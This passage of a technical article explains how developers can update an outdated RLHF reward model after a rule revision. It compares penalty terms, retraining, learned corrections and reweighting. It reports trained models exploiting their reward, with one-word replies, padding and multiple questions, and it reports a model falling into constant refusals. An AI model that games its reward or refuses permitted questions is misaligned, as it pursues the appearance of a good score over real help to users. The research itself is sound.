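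The reward model therefore seems to have remained useful once the penalties offset its worst flaws. But the experiment had no run without the reward model, so it can't show how much the reward model contributed to quality. The reward model was also flawed rather than outdated, because nobody had withdrawn the preferences it had learned.

OpenAI's results on this question are also indirect. The Large model with the rule term scored about the same as the helpfulness-only model on four capability tests. For example, it scored 74.4% against 75.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 38.8% against 38.5% on GPQA. These tests have definite answers, so they do not measure whether clarity or tone declined.

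Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning a new reward from scratch when the old one contains no useful information. When they tried to repair a reward that was a random network, the system trained on the repaired reward never came close to the best possible performance in a simple grid world.

No published study has compared an outdated reward model with a freshly trained one on prompts that the revision did not touch. A developer can test the old model on such prompts at low cost by checking how often it predicts labelers' choices. With 400 new comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a score near 70% would suggest that the old model has lost little, while a score near 50% would mean that it adds only noise.

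### Whether later revisions can go the same way

The OpenAI study tested one set of outdated data, and no published experiment has applied a series of revisions to the same old reward model. The closest evidence is the growing list of penalties used by Baldo and colleagues. In counseling, training was still productive after 20 additions to the list.

Two rules in a long list may describe the same behavior, so a reply that triggers both loses reward twice. Baldo and colleagues checked for duplicates, but some overlap probably remained. For example, the counseling list has separate penalties for restating the patient's words at length before a question and for paraphrasing the patient's last message too elaborately.

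Grading errors also add up as the number of rules grows. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a violation of any given rule in 2% of good replies, and the errors are independent. The grader would then wrongly penalize 2% of good replies with one rule and 33% with 20 rules. Since each penalty subtracts half a point, good replies to the same prompt would differ in reward because of grading errors, and that noise would interfere with the reward model's judgment of style.

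Revisions can also reverse earlier ones. If a developer first tells the model to give medication doses and later tells it to ask the user's age before doing so, it makes sense to rewrite the first rule and refit all the weights together. In PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly add each round of comparisons to a single dataset and fit one correction to all of it, instead of placing a new correction on top of the last. Their results were more stable than those of the other methods in three of the four simulations.

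With each revision, the old reward model's preferences become outdated on more kinds of prompts, so the rule term has more to correct. No one has measured how many revisions it takes before retraining the reward model becomes cheaper than continuing to correct it.

### What happened when researchers retrained

Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model would correct its flaws. They used replies from their counseling runs, which included at least eight for each prompt. In each corrective pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the other reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so.

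The new reward model predicted held-out preferences 78.61% of the time, compared with 78.48% for the old one. That accuracy is a poor measure of the corrected habits unless many of the test pairs involve them. Training with the new reward model gave clearer evidence, as the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

Baldo and colleagues found that the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones. One was replying with a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", which closed the conversation without warmth. The corrective pairs had penalized many kinds of padding, so the new reward model may have learned to favor brevity too strongly. Some old habits remained, including asking several questions at once. Adding penalties during training improved the results with the new reward model as well.

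This experiment concerns exploitation, not revised rules. Retraining after a rule revision may work better, because the developer knows which preference is wrong and can collect data about it. But the same method of choosing pairs would fail on the ibuprofen question. The old reward model scores the full answer too low to pass the 75th-percentile filter, so that answer could never be the preferred reply.

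A small set of new labels may not be enough either. Mu and colleagues fitted a reward model to helpfulness data plus human ratings of only 518 safety replies, the number they had used to tune the grader. The language model trained against it had an F1 of 81.5 and a refusal style of 1.2%. Language models trained against the current-data reward model and the outdated one had higher F1 scores (85.7 and 87.7), even without the rule term. Mu and colleagues suspect that 518 examples were too few to teach the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Because different annotators had labeled the replies for the grader, Mu and colleagues call the comparison with the rule-term run a rough estimate.

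It is also possible to refit a reward model without any new labels. Ackermann and colleagues give each old comparison a weight that depends on how likely its two replies have become:

weight = ( p(A | x) · p(B | x) ) / ( p₀(A | x) · p₀(B | x) )

Here p is the current model's probability of writing a reply and p₀ is the starting model's. Comparisons between replies that the model now tends to write count for more. The researchers flatten the weights heavily because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate. They refit after every 100,000 training samples and then penalize drift from the latest model instead of the original one.

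A large reward model replaced the human labelers to make the experiments affordable. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries 89.6% of the time after two refits, compared with 80.5% after ordinary training. On a chatbot task the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. Part of the improvement came from changing the penalty, which alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% in a separate test with a smaller model. The full method reached 71.7% in that test.

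The refitted reward model would better predict what past labelers would choose among the language model's current replies, but it would not reflect the revised rule. If those labelers preferred that the model refuse medication questions, the refitted reward model would predict that preference more accurately. Refitting could still make the old score gap more predictable, which would help a developer choose a large enough weight for the rule term.

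### Why new labels average with the old ones

Adding new comparisons to a dataset does not cancel the old ones. The reward model's input contains a prompt and a reply, but nothing that identifies the rules the labeler followed. If past labelers preferred declining the ibuprofen question and current ones prefer answering it, the model has to fit both sets of preferences with a single difference in score between the two replies.

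The Bradley–Terry model makes the result easy to calculate. Minimizing the loss sets the predicted chance of choosing the answer equal to its share of all the choices. Let n_old and n_new be the numbers of old and new comparisons, and q_old and q_new the shares in each that favor answering. The fitted gap is

R(answer) − R(decline) = log( ( n_old·q_old + n_new·q_new ) / ( n_old·(1 − q_old) + n_new·(1 − q_new) ) )

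Suppose the dataset has 900 old comparisons, 88% of which favor declining, and that 88% of new comparisons favor answering. These illustrative numbers give the following gaps:

| Comparisons used | Share favoring the answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 900 old | 12% | −2.0 |
| 900 old, 300 new | 31% | −0.8 |
| 900 old, 900 new | 50% | 0.0 |
| 900 old, 2,700 new | 69% | +0.8 |
| 300 new | 88% | +2.0 |

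When trained on the old comparisons plus 300 new ones, the reward model still prefers declining. Trained on the 300 alone, it gives a gap of +2.0. Adding the new comparisons to the old does help, because it narrows the gap in favor of declining and so lowers the weight the rule term needs to override it. With a margin of 1, that weight falls from 3 to 1.8.

Equal numbers of old and new comparisons produce a tie, which can do more harm than expected. In the OpenAI study, a near-tie between refusals and answers came before the constant refusals.

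The balance on the prompts that the revision covers matters more than the balance across the whole dataset, so a developer can concentrate new labels on medication questions. But old comparisons on related topics, such as drug misuse, may still raise the score for refusals, and the formula for a single pair of replies does not include that effect.

A developer can keep the reward model from averaging old and new preferences in three ways. It can delete the comparisons that contradict the revised rule, or have people relabel them, as the GPT-4 team did when it rewrote some conflicting data. It can also add the version of the rules to the reward model's input, so that the model can learn separate preferences for each version. The developer would then always supply the latest version when training the language model. All three methods require records of which instructions each labeler was following.

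### Learning a correction instead

PBRR offers a course between keeping the old reward model unchanged and replacing it. It suits faults that people can recognize but struggle to define in a rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. They train a system on the current reward.
2. They compare its behavior with that of a separate reference system and record which is better.
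3. They fit the correction so that the corrected reward agrees with these preferences.
4. They add the correction to the original reward and train again.

The correction is fitted to stay close to zero where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the fitting favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising that of the better one. On the ibuprofen question, this would lower the score for declining and leave most of the old reward model's other judgments unchanged.

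Across four simulated tasks, PBRR matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch, usually with fewer comparisons. The insulin task most resembles a withdrawn preference, because the original reward emphasized the cost of treatment and penalized actions that kept the patient healthy. PBRR still repaired that reward, although this was the task in which very long training eventually undid the gains.

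Simulated labelers with access to the true reward supplied the preferences. Doubling the setting that controls label noise reduced performance in the grid world, so real labelers might need to supply many more comparisons. No one has yet used PBRR to update an old reward model for a language model.

### When to keep it and when to retrain

Keeping the old reward model makes most sense when the revision is narrow, the grader recognizes violations reliably, and the new behavior has to reach users soon. The developer should first confirm that the rule term outweighs the old reward model's score on replies from late in a trial run, and that the old reward model still predicts raters' choices in new comparisons on unaffected prompts. If the revision concerns a topic that a classifier can identify, not using the old reward model on that topic removes the conflict without new comparisons.

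A learned correction is worth trying when people can agree on which reply is better but nobody can turn the difference into a rule that a grader applies well. It keeps the old reward model's other preferences, so it should need fewer new labels than a full replacement. No one has tested it on language models, though, so a developer would be relying on results from simulations.

Retraining is better when the withdrawn preference affects many kinds of prompts, or when only a very large weight on the grader can overcome it. A weight that large also magnifies the grader's mistakes and can override the judgments of style that were the reason for keeping the old model. Other reasons to retrain are that the old model agrees poorly with newly collected choices on matters the revised rules don't cover, or that the list of corrections is so long that good replies often lose reward by mistake.

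A retrained reward model still needs the rule term, at least in its first runs, because the language model may learn to exploit it in new ways. Retraining also requires clean data. A developer with no record of which instructions applied to which comparisons can't remove the outdated ones, and they will weaken the effect of the new ones. Until that developer has enough new comparisons to leave out the old ones, adding a rule term to the existing reward model is more dependable than retraining.
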